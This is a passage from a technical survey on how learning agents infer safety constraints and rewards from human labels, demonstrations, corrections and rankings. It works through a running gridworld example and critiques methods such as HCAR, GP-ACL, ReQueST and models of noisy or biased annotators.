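Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on 11 simulated control tasks. A script that applied the true cost function replaced the human evaluator. In seven of the tasks, RLSF earned about 80 per cent or more of the reward earned by a standard method that was given the true cost. On Walker2d, where a two-legged robot has a speed limit, RLSF earned 2,783 and the standard method 2,947, and both violated the constraint on fewer than 0.2 per cent of steps. On Car Circle, which limits position, RLSF earned 9.4 and the standard method 14.3. The comparison is somewhat unfair to RLSF, because its figures are averages over six runs and the standard method's are from its best run.

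Novelty sampling generated about 1,950 queries on average. The alternatives had a budget of 2,000 and chose trajectories at random or by the entropy of the model's predictions. Averaged over three runs, novelty did best, followed by entropy and then random choice. The comparison didn't include an ensemble, so it doesn't show that novelty is better than committee disagreement. The entropy score also has the problem with noisy labels, because a safe state that appears equally often in safe and unsafe segments keeps an estimated probability of 50 per cent however many labels the learner collects.

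Whole-episode labels were not enough for the driving scenarios and the hardest navigation tasks, so the evaluator labelled every state separately. At the start of training, the simulated driver broke the rules so often that any long segment would have been unsafe.

Choosing queries by novelty can also miss questions that matter. Suppose the evaluator in the running example labels the whole 8-step route unsafe. The agent has then received feedback on both p1 and p2, so a later route that crosses only p1, on otherwise familiar ground, contains nothing novel. Under RLSF, the agent would not ask about that route and would treat both patches as forbidden, though one may be permitted. Comparing hypotheses would show that the label leaves open which patch is forbidden, or whether both are.

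### Testing one suspected constraint at a time

The same problem arises in constraint programming, where there is no agent or environment. A user describes variables and rules, such as the timeslot of each exam and which exams may not clash, and a solver finds an assignment that satisfies all the rules. In constraint acquisition, the learner works out the rules from examples and questions. It usually asks membership queries, in which it presents an assignment, such as a complete timetable, and asks whether it is valid.

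In an informative membership query, the assignment satisfies every constraint the learner has accepted and violates at least one remaining candidate. If the expert answers "valid", the learner can discard every candidate the assignment violates. If the expert answers "invalid", at least one of those candidates is a real constraint, assuming the candidate list is complete, but when there are several the learner doesn't know which. The learner faces the same ambiguity about p1 and p2 after the expert avoided the 8-step route.

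Balafas, Tsouros and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Over-Fitting in Constraint Acquisition via Query-Driven Interactive Refinement*, reduce this ambiguity by violating one candidate constraint at a time. Their method, HCAR, first infers candidates from patterns in a few valid solutions. From two solved 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles, it might infer that the numbers on the main diagonal must all differ, because they happen to differ in both. To test this, it builds a grid that repeats a number on the diagonal but satisfies every other accepted or candidate constraint. In the running example, the equivalent would be a route that crosses p1 but otherwise stays on permitted ground.

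One "valid" answer refutes the candidate. An "invalid" answer is weaker evidence for it, because the grid may break a rule that is not among this stage's candidates. HCAR therefore multiplies the odds that the candidate is real by only 0.58/0.42, or about 1.38. One "invalid" answer raises a candidate's probability from 0.6 to 0.67, and it takes six to reach the acceptance threshold of 0.9. When HCAR rejects a constraint, it also tries versions with one variable removed, in case the rule was right but covered too much.

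Balafas and colleagues compared HCAR with a version that skipped the refinement stage on five problems, starting with five valid solutions for each. Without refinement, the learned models accepted between 33 and 82 per cent of the valid solutions in a test sample. With refinement, they accepted all of them.

| Problem | Valid solutions accepted without refinement | Queries without refinement | Queries with refinement |
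|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 82% | 450 | 808 |
| Football scheduling | 71% | 61 | 251 |
| Exam timetabling | 64% | 124 | 172 |
| Allocating virtual machines | 39% | 145 | 351 |
| Nurse rostering | 33% | 189 | 275 |

A second table in the paper gives different figures for what appear to be the same runs, with acceptance as low as 11 per cent without refinement and 858 queries for Sudoku with it. Both tables support the conclusion that refinement removes false constraints but requires more queries. Each acceptance rate comes from 100 sampled solutions, so even with a perfect score, a small share of valid solutions could be wrongly rejected. In earlier work, learning Sudoku through queries alone took 6,672 of them. Even HCAR's 808 queries are a lot to ask of a person, and that run took only 234 seconds, so a program must have supplied the answers.

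When Balafas and colleagues replaced the gradual updates with a single answer to decide each candidate, acceptance of valid solutions fell from 100 per cent to 48 per cent for virtual machines and 36 per cent for nurse rostering. A single "invalid" answer was often a coincidence, despite the effort to isolate the candidate.

HCAR also accepts a candidate without asking anything if it finds no assignment that violates that candidate alone. This is reasonable if other true rules imply the candidate, but those rules may be false too. Suppose HCAR has two false candidates, one limiting the combined load of machines A, B and C to 20, and the other limiting the combined load of A, B, C and D to 20. Any assignment that breaks the first limit also breaks the second, so HCAR accepts the first limit if it tests that one before the other. Even if a later answer refutes the second limit, the first stays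 in the model.

### When all the hypotheses share a mistake

If every hypothesis makes the same mistake about a state, they all agree on it, so the learner never asks the expert the question that would reveal the mistake. This may be happening with q in the running example. All six hypotheses forbid q because the expert didn't take the 10-step route, but the expert may not have known about that route. Vote entropy, posterior variance and information gain are all 0 for q, and drawing a million hypotheses from the same posterior wouldn't change that.

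Asking about q becomes informative under a weaker assumption about the expert. If the expert's route may be up to 25 per cent longer than the best permitted one, the plausible set grows from 6 hypotheses to 12, as in the first section. Half of the 12 permit q, so an answer about q now provides 1 bit of information. The earlier value of zero therefore depends on the assumption that the expert is optimal, which none of the questions tested.

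The preference for minimal constraints can prevent disagreement about r in the same way, because every model in an ensemble trained with it permits r. An ensemble trained to forbid everything the expert didn't visit would show no disagreement either, because every model would forbid r.

A larger ensemble helps only to the extent that its members make different errors. If each of five models has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong about a state, all five are wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, but 20 per cent of the time if they always make the same errors. Models with the same training data and inputs are likely to make similar errors, especially when the rule depends on something their inputs don't include. For example, if a patch is closed only at night and no model receives the time of day, retraining won't make the models disagree about the patch for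 the right reason.

The guarantees of the methods above don't cover this failure. Melo and Lopes's bound assumes that the true hypothesis is in the set, and constraint acquisition assumes that the learner can express the true rules in its language of candidates. Novelty sampling gives partial protection, because the learner asks about unfamiliar states even if all its models would agree about them. It doesn't help with familiar states, or when two states that differ under the rules have the same code. To find a shared mistake in those cases, the learner has to ask about some states on which its hypotheses agree, for example in a random audit.

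## Asking for demonstrations from chosen starts and goals

A demonstration can reveal more than a yes-or-no answer about one place or route, because it shows that every place on the expert's path is allowed, and the path's shape shows where a constraint changed the route. The learner chooses only the start and goal, but it can pick ones that will probably force the expert to go around the part of the boundary the learner knows least about.

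### Why a bend is informative

Suppose the expert can move freely on a plane and wants to minimize the sum of squared distances between successive points p₁, p₂, …. If nothing is in the way, the best path is a straight line with evenly spaced points. This path shows that the ground it crosses is permitted, but gives no information about where the permitted ground ends. If the path bends, a constraint must have stopped the expert from cutting the corner.

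The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions make this exact. Let g be a function that is positive on forbidden ground, zero on the boundary and negative elsewhere. At each intermediate point of an optimal path,

$$2\,(2p_t-p_{t-1}-p_{t+1})+\lambda_t\nabla g(p_t)=0, \qquad \lambda_t\ge 0, \qquad \lambda_t\, g(p_t)=0 .$$

The first term is the rate at which the cost changes as p_t moves. The gradient ∇g points towards forbidden ground, and the multiplier λ_t must be zero unless p_t lies on the boundary. If three successive points are (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), the first term at the middle point is (0, 4), so λ∇g must be (0, −4). The multiplier is therefore not zero, so (0, 1) lies on the boundary and the forbidden ground is directly below it. The learner can't recover the gradient's length, but its direction is enough to show which way the boundary runs.

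A car's path may also bend because the car can't turn sharply. Chou, Wang and Berenson (2021), in *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, therefore check whether the known limits on movement alone could explain each point of the path. If they can't, the point must be a contact with the unknown boundary. They also check whether other gradient directions would fit equally well, and keep only contacts with a single possible direction. In a test with a simulated car on hilly ground, the method correctly found no contact on a path that curved only because of the car's dynamics. It missed some contacts where the boundary was flat, because a driver who follows a straight wall would gain nothing by crossing it and so takes the same path as without the wall.

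Demonstrations reveal more about a constraint when they touch its boundary in different places than when they touch it repeatedly in one place. *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (Papadimitriou and Li, 2023) proves that n linearly independent contact states determine a linear constraint in n dimensions, if the learner knows when the expert was on the boundary. In a plane, two contact points determine a straight boundary, or one if the learner also knows the direction of the gradient.

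### Filling in the boundary between contacts

The learner needs an assumption about shape to turn separate contacts into a boundary. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2019) extends Chou and colleagues' proof of the outer-layer limit to constraints with a known type of shape. For these constraints, the learner can also establish whatever the outer layer implies about the interior. For instance, if the obstacle must be a box, two forbidden points at opposite corners imply that everything between them is forbidden.

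When the shape is unknown, the learner can fit a Gaussian process, which models g as a smooth random function. It gives an estimate μ and a variance v at every place z:

$$\mu(z)=k(z,X)\,[k(X,X)+\sigma^2 I]^{-1}Y, \qquad v(z)=k(z,z)-k(z,X)\,[k(X,X)+\sigma^2 I]^{-1}k(X,z) .$$

X holds the contact points, Y holds the values of g there, σ² is the noise variance, and k measures how closely the values at two places are related. The version that includes gradients has the same form. The posterior variance is low near contacts and high far from them. For a fixed k and σ², it depends on where the contacts are, not on the values there, so the learner can tell in advance which new contacts would reduce it most.

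The simulated car shows why new contacts matter. After nine demonstrations, the learned constraint wrongly allowed 1.74 per cent of states and wrongly forbade 0.42 per cent. When Chou and colleagues required the estimate to be at least two standard deviations on the safe side, the share wrongly allowed fell to 0.07 per cent, but the share wrongly forbidden rose to 65 per cent because most of the map was too far from any contact to meet the requirement.

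### How GP-ACL chooses a start and a goal

*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, by Qiu, Chiu and Chou, presents an algorithm called GP-ACL that chooses demonstrations to reduce this uncertainty:

1. Extract the contacts and gradient directions from the demonstrations so far, and fit a Gaussian process to them.
2. Draw several plausible constraint functions from the process. Each one has its own boundary.
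3. On each sampled boundary, find the point where the variance v is highest.
4. Choose starts and goals for which the expert's best path should touch the true boundary near that point.
5. Collect the demonstrations, add them to the data and return to step 1.

Step 3 searches only the sampled boundaries because the most uncertain place overall may be far from any plausible obstacle, where the expert would walk in a straight line. In the experiments, a scale factor between 0.1 and 0.3 reduced the random variation in step 2. Ordinary draws from the posterior have a factor of 1, so the sampled boundaries stayed closer to the average than ordinary draws would.

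Step 4 uses two searches. One suits places where the obstacle bulges outwards (is locally convex). The learner moves a short distance from the uncertain point into the forbidden region and draws a line through the new point, parallel to the boundary. In three or more dimensions, it picks the parallel direction in which the forbidden region extends furthest. It then follows the line both ways until it reaches permitted points, and uses those two points as the start and the goal.

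For example, a round obstacle might have a radius of 5 metres and be centred at (0, 0), with the uncertain point at its top, (0, 5). If the learner moves 20 centimetres inwards, the horizontal line at height 4.8 leaves the obstacle 1.4 metres to either side. The direct route between these two points is 2.8 metres long but crosses forbidden ground. The shortest permitted route is just under 4 centimetres longer and follows the boundary over the top, passing through the uncertain point.

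This search works badly in a notch, because the obstacle rises on both sides and the line stays in forbidden ground for a long way. The other search therefore runs at right angles to the boundary. It puts one end in the notch, just outside the uncertain point, and the other on the far side of the obstacle, so the expert has to leave the notch and go round. Qiu and colleagues expect the resulting path to touch the boundary. But if the expert only minimises length, the path will touch the rim of the notch rather than the bottom, because a shortest path, like a taut string, presses against an obstacle only where the obstacle bulges. The learner then has to infer the rest of the notch from the contacts at the rim.

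Since the learner doesn't know the true shape, it runs both searches for every sampled constraint. Ten samples would require 20 demonstrations per round.

### Accuracy against random starts and goals

Qiu and colleagues compared GP-ACL with a learner that picked starts and goals at random. They measured accuracy as the share of random test points that the learned constraint correctly classified as permitted or forbidden. The unicycle is a simple model of a wheeled vehicle, and the point mass is an object the expert steers by accelerating it.

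| Simulated system and obstacle | Accuracy, GP-ACL | Accuracy, random | Errors, GP-ACL | Errors, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, first obstacle | 0.9996 | 0.9788 | 0.04% | 2.12% |
| Unicycle, second obstacle | 1.0 | 0.9912 | 0% | 0.88% |
| Unicycle, third obstacle | 0.9956 | 0.9492 | 0.44% | 5.08% |
| Quadcopter, hourglass | 0.9919 | 0.9423 | 0.81% | 5.77% |
| Point mass in 3D, three joined ellipsoids | 0.9914 | 0.9724 | 0.86% | 2.76% |
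| Point mass in 2D, rectangle | 0.9762 | 0.9692 | 2.38% | 3.08% |

GP-ACL made far fewer errors than random choice, although their accuracies look similar because most test points are easy to classify. On the three unicycle tasks, with 2,500 test points each, GP-ACL made 1, 0 and 11 errors, while random choice made 53, 22 and 127. On the quadcopter task, GP-ACL made about a seventh as many errors as random choice. In the unicycle tests, the difference came mainly from points near the boundary, where an agent looking for short routes will travel. The advantage was smallest for the rectangle, probably because a Gaussian process favours smooth functions and fits sharp corners poorly.

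These figures combine wrongly forbidden and wrongly allowed points, so they don't show how often an agent would break the rule. Qiu and colleagues also give a single accuracy for each method and task, so we can't tell how much the results depended on the random starts. They also tested a seven-joint robot arm, both in simulation and with a real arm and obstacle. GP-ACL did better on the error maps there as well, but the researchers give no accuracy figure, citing the difficulty of sampling a seven-dimensional space.

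### What the method takes for granted

GP-ACL requires the exact objective that the expert is minimising. If the expert in the round-obstacle example also prefers to stay half a metre away from obstacles, the path bends half a metre too early. The learner then places the boundary at a radius of 5.5 metres, which makes the forbidden area 21 per cent larger than the obstacle.

A learner does not always need to know the objective in full. How much it can infer depends on how many kinds of behaviour the uncertain objective allows. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) used the same demonstrations with two families of possible objectives. One had only two unknown weights, but they could be negative, so the expert might have been trying to lengthen the path in an environment with no obstacle, and the learner could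 establish nothing. The other had 20 unknown weights, all of which penalised movement, and the learner recovered the box-shaped obstacle completely.

The demonstrator also has to be very precise. In the round-obstacle example, the whole detour is less than 4 centimetres, and a person's path could easily vary by more than that. Any small wobble unbalances the optimality equation, so a strict test would find a contact at each one. Chou and colleagues handle imperfect demonstrations by looking for the constraint that violates the optimality conditions least. From five human demonstrations recorded in virtual reality, they estimated 15 constraint parameters for a robot arm that serves drinks. Relaxing the conditions this way gives up the guarantee that everything the learner certifies as safe is safe, because the size of the violation doesn't show how far a demonstration is from optimal.

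GP-ACL doesn't require the expert to have found the best route overall, only one that no small change would improve. This standard is easier for people to meet, but it makes their demonstrations weaker evidence. A bend in the route shows where an obstacle begins, but not how far it extends behind that point. In one of Chou and colleagues' examples, a line with no thickness explained the demonstrations as well as a solid box did.

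The expert must also be able to start and finish where the learner asks. GP-ACL places the start and goal as close to the uncertain boundary as it can. In the experiments, it usually required only a 55 per cent probability that each point was permitted, and 30 per cent for one end of the notch search. (The printed formula has the wrong sign and would apply these thresholds to the probability that a point is forbidden.) The algorithm has no step for a start that turns out to be forbidden, although a person's refusal to begin there would be useful evidence.

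The tests do not show how well GP-ACL works when demonstrations reflect human habits. In the simulations, the expert was an optimiser with access to the true constraint, and the demonstrations in the hardware test minimised the same prescribed cost.

### Changing the environment instead

If the learner in the running example can block the 12-step route, it can find out whether r is permitted, because the expert must then either take the 14-step route across r or refuse the trip. Blocking the route changes the environment's dynamics, meaning which moves are possible and where they lead, but not the start or the goal.

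Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this kind of choice for unknown rewards. Their learner has a fixed set of environments with the same reward but different dynamics. It requests a demonstration in the environment that offers the most information relative to what it already has. Suppose the reward has two unknown weights, and the learner has 10 units of information about the first and 1 about the second. An environment that offers 2 units about the first weight has a relative gain of 2/10 = 0.2, while one that offers 0.5 units about the second has a relative gain of 0.5/1 = 0.5, so the learner chooses the second environment.

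The method first cycles through all the environments to get a reliable estimate. After that, the guaranteed worst-case loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments are available. In tests with 100 random mazes, a version without the initial cycling did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling alone did with 100. The full method caught up with that version only after about 60 demonstrations, so the initial cycling, which the proof requires, was a disadvantage in practice. When all the environments revealed the same information about the reward, choosing among them made no difference.

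The learner often selected mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. The simulated expert then moved at random, which showed that no reachable place was better than another. A task that looks pointless can therefore be informative, like the trip the expert refuses because r is forbidden. But Villin and colleagues' results cover small, discrete environments, rewards that are linear in known features, and simulated experts. They don't include constraints, so the fivefold saving may not carry over to learning them.

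### Disturbing the expert to find a limit on risk

Some limits concern how much risk a person will accept, and these appear only when something unpredictable might happen. In *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the expert doesn't know how likely each disturbance is. They consider a set of plausible probabilities, called the risk envelope, and choose the action with the lowest worst-case expected cost over that set. Suppose following a car closely costs a driver 10 if the car brakes and 0 otherwise, while dropping back always costs 2. If the driver follows closely, every braking probability in their risk envelope must be 0.2 or lower.

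Each demonstration again cuts away part of the space of probabilities through the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions. Similar situations produce nearly identical cuts, so the learner favours disturbances expected to produce a cut in a new direction. On six randomly generated systems with simulated experts, this strategy reduced prediction error faster and more consistently than sampling disturbances from a fixed distribution.

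The paper also describes a driving-simulator experiment in which the learner controlled the car ahead and chose whether to accelerate, brake or keep its speed. It analyses one continuous session and doesn't compare active with passive choice, because people tend to change their driving style between sessions. The experiment shows that the method can run with a human driver, but not that active choice makes it learn faster. On a real road, braking to see how the driver behind reacts would create the danger the learner is meant to model.

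### When a demonstration is worth more than a label

A demonstration has the greatest advantage over yes-or-no questions when the learner needs to find a boundary in continuous space. Locating one boundary point to within a centimetre along a 10-metre line takes about ten answers, even if each answer halves the remaining distance, and finding the boundary's direction takes more. A demonstration that touches the boundary once provides both the position and the direction at that point.

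A demonstration can also distinguish between more than two possibilities. Suppose the learner in the running example sets a task with three routes. The shortest crosses only p1, the second shortest crosses only r, and the longest stays on permitted ground. The expert takes the shortest route if p1 is permitted, the second shortest if p1 is forbidden but r is permitted, and the longest if both are forbidden. Each outcome fits two of the six remaining hypotheses, so the demonstration provides log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, while a yes-or-no label provides at most 1. One label query then identifies the true hypothesis, whereas labels alone would take 2⅔ queries on average.

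A label is better than a demonstration when the expert would have no reason to go near the place, or when the place is deep inside an obstacle or at the bottom of a notch. It also doesn't require the learner to know the expert's objective. If the three-route expert avoids p1 because it is muddy, the learner will wrongly conclude from a demonstration that p1 is forbidden, but it would get the right answer by asking directly. A demonstration also usually takes the expert more time, so it has to provide enough extra information to be worth the effort.

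## Choosing the form of a question and allowing for wrong answers

Besides asking for labels and demonstrations, the learner can ask the expert to judge a whole route, approve a planned action, step in when something goes wrong, or say which of two actions is safer. These forms of question differ in how much an answer rules out, how much effort answering takes, and how badly a wrong answer misleads the learner.

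### What each form of answer rules out

Suppose a new route in the running example crosses r and then p1, and otherwise stays on permitted ground. If the six hypotheses are equally likely and the expert makes no mistakes, one question provides the following:

| Question | Information | What may remain unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Is r permitted? | 1 bit | p1 and p2 |
| Is p1 permitted? | 0.92 bits | r, and also p2 if p1 is forbidden |
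| Is the whole route permitted? | 0.65 bits | after a "no", whether r, p1 or both are forbidden |
| Will you stop me at the first forbidden patch? | 1.46 bits | p1, if the expert stops the agent at r |
| Which is safer, r or p1? | 0.48 bits | whether the expert had any reason for the choice |
| The same, with "no difference" allowed | 1.46 bits | after "no difference", whether both are permitted or both forbidden |

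Asking for a label on a whole route is efficient when the answer is likely to be "yes", because a single "yes" clears every patch. Here a "no" has probability 5/6 and leaves five hypotheses. The learner can then locate the fault by asking about half of the route at a time, as in the earlier search for one forbidden cell among 100.

A correction shows where the run went wrong and provides an acceptable alternative, but the expert has to watch the whole run and intervene in time. The learner can also infer too much from a correction. If three of four possible moves are permitted and the expert replaces the forbidden one with one of the three, a learner that assumes only the expert's choice is acceptable will wrongly forbid the other two.

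Rankings are easy to give, but they only put options in order and don't show where the limit lies. When r and p1 are both permitted or both forbidden, which happens in half the cases, an expert who has to choose one can only guess. Letting the expert answer "no difference" triples the information the answer provides. In user studies on learning rewards, *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) found that the learner learned more from answers on a scale, which show how much better one option is, than from choices.

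In an approval request, the agent asks whether an action it plans to take is acceptable. The answer provides the same information as a label on that action and takes as little time to give, but the agent can't learn from a refusal what to do instead.

Two quick questions can be a better use of the expert's time than the single most informative one. If a label takes ten seconds and supervising the route takes a minute, asking about r and p1 separately provides 1.92 bits in 20 seconds, while supervision provides 1.46 bits in 60 seconds. Supervision is more useful on a route with hundreds of patches, where the learner doesn't know which ones to ask about.

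### Choosing the format as well as the state

Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, let a robot choose both where to ask and in what format. The robot knows its task but not which actions have harmful side effects, such as breaking a vase. It also has a model of the user, which gives each format f a cost C(f) and a probability ψ(f) that the user will answer. The method repeats four steps:

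1. Group states with similar features and sample some states from each group. Take more from groups where the latest answers differed most from the robot's predictions.
2. Choose the format with the highest score.
3. Ask about the sampled states in that format.
4. Convert any answers into labels (no harm, mild harm or severe harm), retrain a classifier on them and update the scores. Stop when the budget runs out.

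The score in round t is

$$\frac{\psi(f)}{V_f\,C(f)}+\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_f+\epsilon}} ,$$

where n_f is the number of times the user has answered in format f and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The second term favours formats the robot has rarely used. V_f is the average mismatch between the labels and the classifier's predictions after retraining.

Anand and Saisubramanian call V_f in the first term the information gain and aim to maximise it, but the formula divides by it. A small mismatch after retraining may mean that the answers improved the classifier a lot or that they only confirmed its existing predictions. V_f also starts at 0, so the first scores are undefined. A better measure would be how much the answers reduce the mismatch, and it would belong in the numerator.

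In four simulated tasks, the method's side-effect penalties were similar to or lower than those of the alternatives, which included always using the least demanding format and sampling states at random. Avoiding side effects made the robot's trips longer. In a city with grass and puddles, the average trip took 49 steps, compared with 36 for a robot that ignored side effects and 51 for one that knew them all. In the vase task, it took 63 steps, compared with 54 for the fully informed robot, so some of the extra distance was probably unnecessary.

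Among single formats, corrections reduced harm with the least feedback, while approvals needed many more answers. Rankings did poorly alone but helped when combined with corrections. When a robot had to push a box, asking for demonstrated actions before corrections worked better with a small budget, but the reverse order worked better in the vase task. A designer would struggle to predict the right order, which supports choosing the format adaptively.

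The tests don't measure human effort. A simulated user gave the answers in three of the tasks, and in the fourth, an Atari game, the answers came from recordings of human players' moves and gaze. The method assumes that every answer is accurate, and it takes the costs and response probabilities as given. It also assumes that these probabilities are the same everywhere, although a passenger who will approve a parking manoeuvre may not answer at a busy junction. The learning problems were also small. The city had only three kinds of ground: concrete, grass, and grass with a puddle.

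### Sorting demonstrations into ranked groups

Ranking every pair of demonstrations takes a lot of work. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown instead ask the user to sort demonstrations into a few groups, such as good, bad and very bad. Sorting 30 demonstrations into three groups of ten gives 300 comparisons between demonstrations in different groups.

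The user can also say how far apart the groups are. Knowing that one route is better than a second, and the second better than a third, doesn't reveal whether the second is a minor lapse or almost as bad as the third. The method therefore adds a margin m to a standard model of choice. If demonstration i is in a better group than demonstration j, the probability of that ranking is

$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{e^{\beta \bar r_i-m}}{e^{\beta \bar r_i-m}+e^{\beta \bar r_j}} .$$

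Here r̄ is a demonstration's average reward per step, including penalties for the suspected constraints, and β measures how consistently the user ranks by reward. With β = 1 and no margin, a lead of 2 per step makes the ranking 88 per cent likely. With a margin of 2, the same lead makes the ranking 50 per cent likely, and reaching 88 per cent requires a lead of 4. The learner must therefore infer larger penalties to explain groups that are far apart.

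The algorithm draws samples from the posterior by repeatedly changing whether one feature counts as a constraint, or how large its penalty is, and checking how well the result explains the rankings. Each check only requires adding up rewards along the existing demonstrations, so the learner doesn't have to train a new policy. One test environment had two forbidden regions, with true penalties of 10 and 100. Papadimitriou and Brown report more accurate inference than with earlier methods across four simulated environments. The demonstrations came from trained policies instead of people.

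Averaging over steps can hide short violations. A single step with a penalty of 100 lowers the average by 10 in a 10-step demonstration but by only 1 in a 100-step one. The comparisons are also not independent. If the user puts a good demonstration in the bad group by mistake, the learner receives about ten wrong comparisons. The inferred constraints are soft penalties, so a large enough reward can still outweigh them. The lower groups also have to contain violations, which someone must commit or simulate.

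### Asking about imagined behaviour

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST, a method that asks the user about imaginary behaviour, so the agent can learn that a state is dangerous without entering it. ReQueST first learns a model of how the environment changes in response to actions, then uses optimisation to construct imaginary trajectories. The user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. The agent therefore doesn't have to work out which part of a rejected route was at fault, but the user has to give many labels.

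In each round, ReQueST constructs four trajectories. One maximises disagreement in an ensemble of reward models, one is as different as possible from the trajectories already labelled, and the other two have the highest and lowest predicted rewards. These last two can expose mistakes that every model in the ensemble shares. In the running example, a trajectory chosen to look as bad as possible might well cross q, which all six hypotheses forbid, and the user could then say that q is permitted.

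ReQueST also controls how realistic the trajectories are by maximising

$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau) ,$$

where J is one of the four aims, p(τ) is the probability of trajectory τ under the learned model, and a larger λ favours more realistic behaviour. In a simulated car race, fully feasible trajectories worked best, since unrealistic images can be hard to label. In a two-dimensional navigation task, the method had to be free to show states that the agent couldn't easily reach from its starting point.

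That navigation task had a trap in the corner opposite the agent's starting point in training. In the final test, the agent started in that corner. ReQueST recognised all the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap. Methods limited to questions about the agent's behaviour in training recognised none of them, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time. Reddy and colleagues designed the task so that those methods would rarely encounter the trap. Random questions about positions across the whole map also worked, though more slowly. Much of ReQueST's advantage therefore came from being able to ask about any position.

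The users in these tests were simulated, and the safety claim covers only the questioning stage. The agent first learned its model of the environment by taking random actions, which could lead it into unsafe states. Reddy and colleagues suggest training the model on safe demonstrations and records of past failures instead. But a model with little data on dangerous situations may predict their consequences badly, and the user would then be labelling outcomes that wouldn't happen.

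### How many answers are enough

Experts make mistakes, so the learner should usually adjust the probabilities of the hypotheses after an answer without ruling any out. In the running example, p1 is permitted with probability 1/3, which means odds of 1 to 2. Suppose the expert is wrong 10 per cent of the time, whether or not p1 is permitted. An answer of "permitted" is then 0.9/0.1 = 9 times as likely if p1 is permitted as if it is forbidden, so it multiplies the odds by 9. After n such answers with independent errors,

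$$\text{odds}=\tfrac12\times 9^{\,n}, \qquad P(\text{p1 permitted})=\frac{9^n}{9^n+2} .$$

This gives a probability of 0.82 after one answer of "permitted", 0.976 after two and 0.997 after three. An answer of "forbidden" divides the odds by 9, so it cancels one answer of "permitted".

The number of answers needed depends on how bad a violation would be. In the earlier task, crossing p1 saves 4 steps over the detour. If a violation is as bad as L extra steps, crossing is worth the risk after one "permitted" answer only if L is below 22. The limit rises to 166 after two such answers and 1,462 after three. With a hard constraint, the designer has to choose a level of confidence, because no number of fallible answers brings certainty. Reaching 99.9 per cent takes four "permitted" answers in a row.

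### Repeating a question to the same person

The calculation is wrong if the expert makes the same mistake every time. Suppose the 10 per cent is the chance that the expert has confused p1 with the patch next to it. The second answer will then match the first whether p1 is permitted or forbidden, so it doesn't change the odds.

Most people are probably somewhere between these cases. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a fixed misunderstanding that reverses the expert's view of p1, and the expert also gives the opposite of the intended answer one time in 18. A single answer is still wrong 10 per cent of the time, but repetition now helps much less:

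| Answers of "permitted" | Independent errors | Misunderstanding and slips | Fixed misunderstanding only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| 2 | 0.976 | 0.899 | 0.818 |
| 3 | 0.997 | 0.904 | 0.818 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.905 | 0.818 |

Asking a second person helps only if they don't misunderstand the question in the same way as the first. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, attribute labelling errors to the difficulty of the item, the stable tendencies of the person labelling it and passing influences such as tiredness. Asking the same person again averages out only the passing influences. Asking different people also averages out their individual tendencies, but a confusing item may mislead all of them.

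They fitted this model to judgments by four annotators on 500 pairs of sentences. The item accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in error that the model attributed to the three sources. The odds of error were about nine times as high for ambiguous items, though this is partly circular because they identified ambiguity from the annotations themselves. If constraint questions behave similarly, rewording a question or adding a picture may help more than asking another person.

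Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, model shared bias directly. They represent the probability that a reviewer agrees with an existing label as

$$P(\text{agree})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\pm w+\Delta)}} ,$$

with +w if the label is correct and −w if it is wrong. Here w measures the reviewer's ability and Δ the push from a shared bias. With w = 2.2 and no bias, reviewers endorse a correct label 90 per cent of the time and a wrong one 10 per cent. With a bias of Δ = 4.4 towards the existing label, they endorse a wrong one 90 per cent of the time as well. More endorsements can't distinguish an unbiased review of a correct label from a biased review of a wrong one. Yang and colleagues prove that a learner that treats such answers as independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label.

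Their method keeps a joint probability for whether the label is correct and whether the bias is present. This makes it possible to request a new label instead of another review, which helps if the new source is less exposed to the bias. With Δ = 1, for example, the new source would agree with a wrong label only 23 per cent of the time. For a robot, the equivalent would be to show a map to someone who hasn't seen the first answer and ask which patches are permitted, instead of asking whether p1 is permitted "as you said".

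The measured gains are modest. Where shared bias made repeated reviews unreliable, the method reduced expected loss by an average of 4.65 per cent compared with tracking correctness and bias separately. Planning several questions ahead instead of one reduced expected loss by 10.05 per cent. The tests covered data labelling, and the planning guarantee assumes that the strength of the bias is known.

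### Choosing whom to ask

*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) estimates each person's reliability from their answers. If someone is right with probability C, their answer multiplies the odds in its favour by C/(1 − C). The simulated trainers were right 90, 80, 60 and 30 per cent of the time. An answer from the 30 per cent trainer is evidence for the opposite, since "permitted" multiplies the odds that the action is permitted by 3/7. The learner asks about those of its recent actions whose optimality is most uncertain.

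Compared with asking about random actions, this raised a measure of learning speed by less than 1 per cent in a taxi task with many good routes. On the most constrained of four frozen-lake maps, where the agent had to pass through particular gates, the gain was 38 per cent. In a diabetes simulator, it increased the time three virtual patients spent in the healthy glucose range by 5 to 8 percentage points. But the method treats the trainers' errors as independent. If most of them share a mistake, the learner may rate them as reliable and discount the one who is right.

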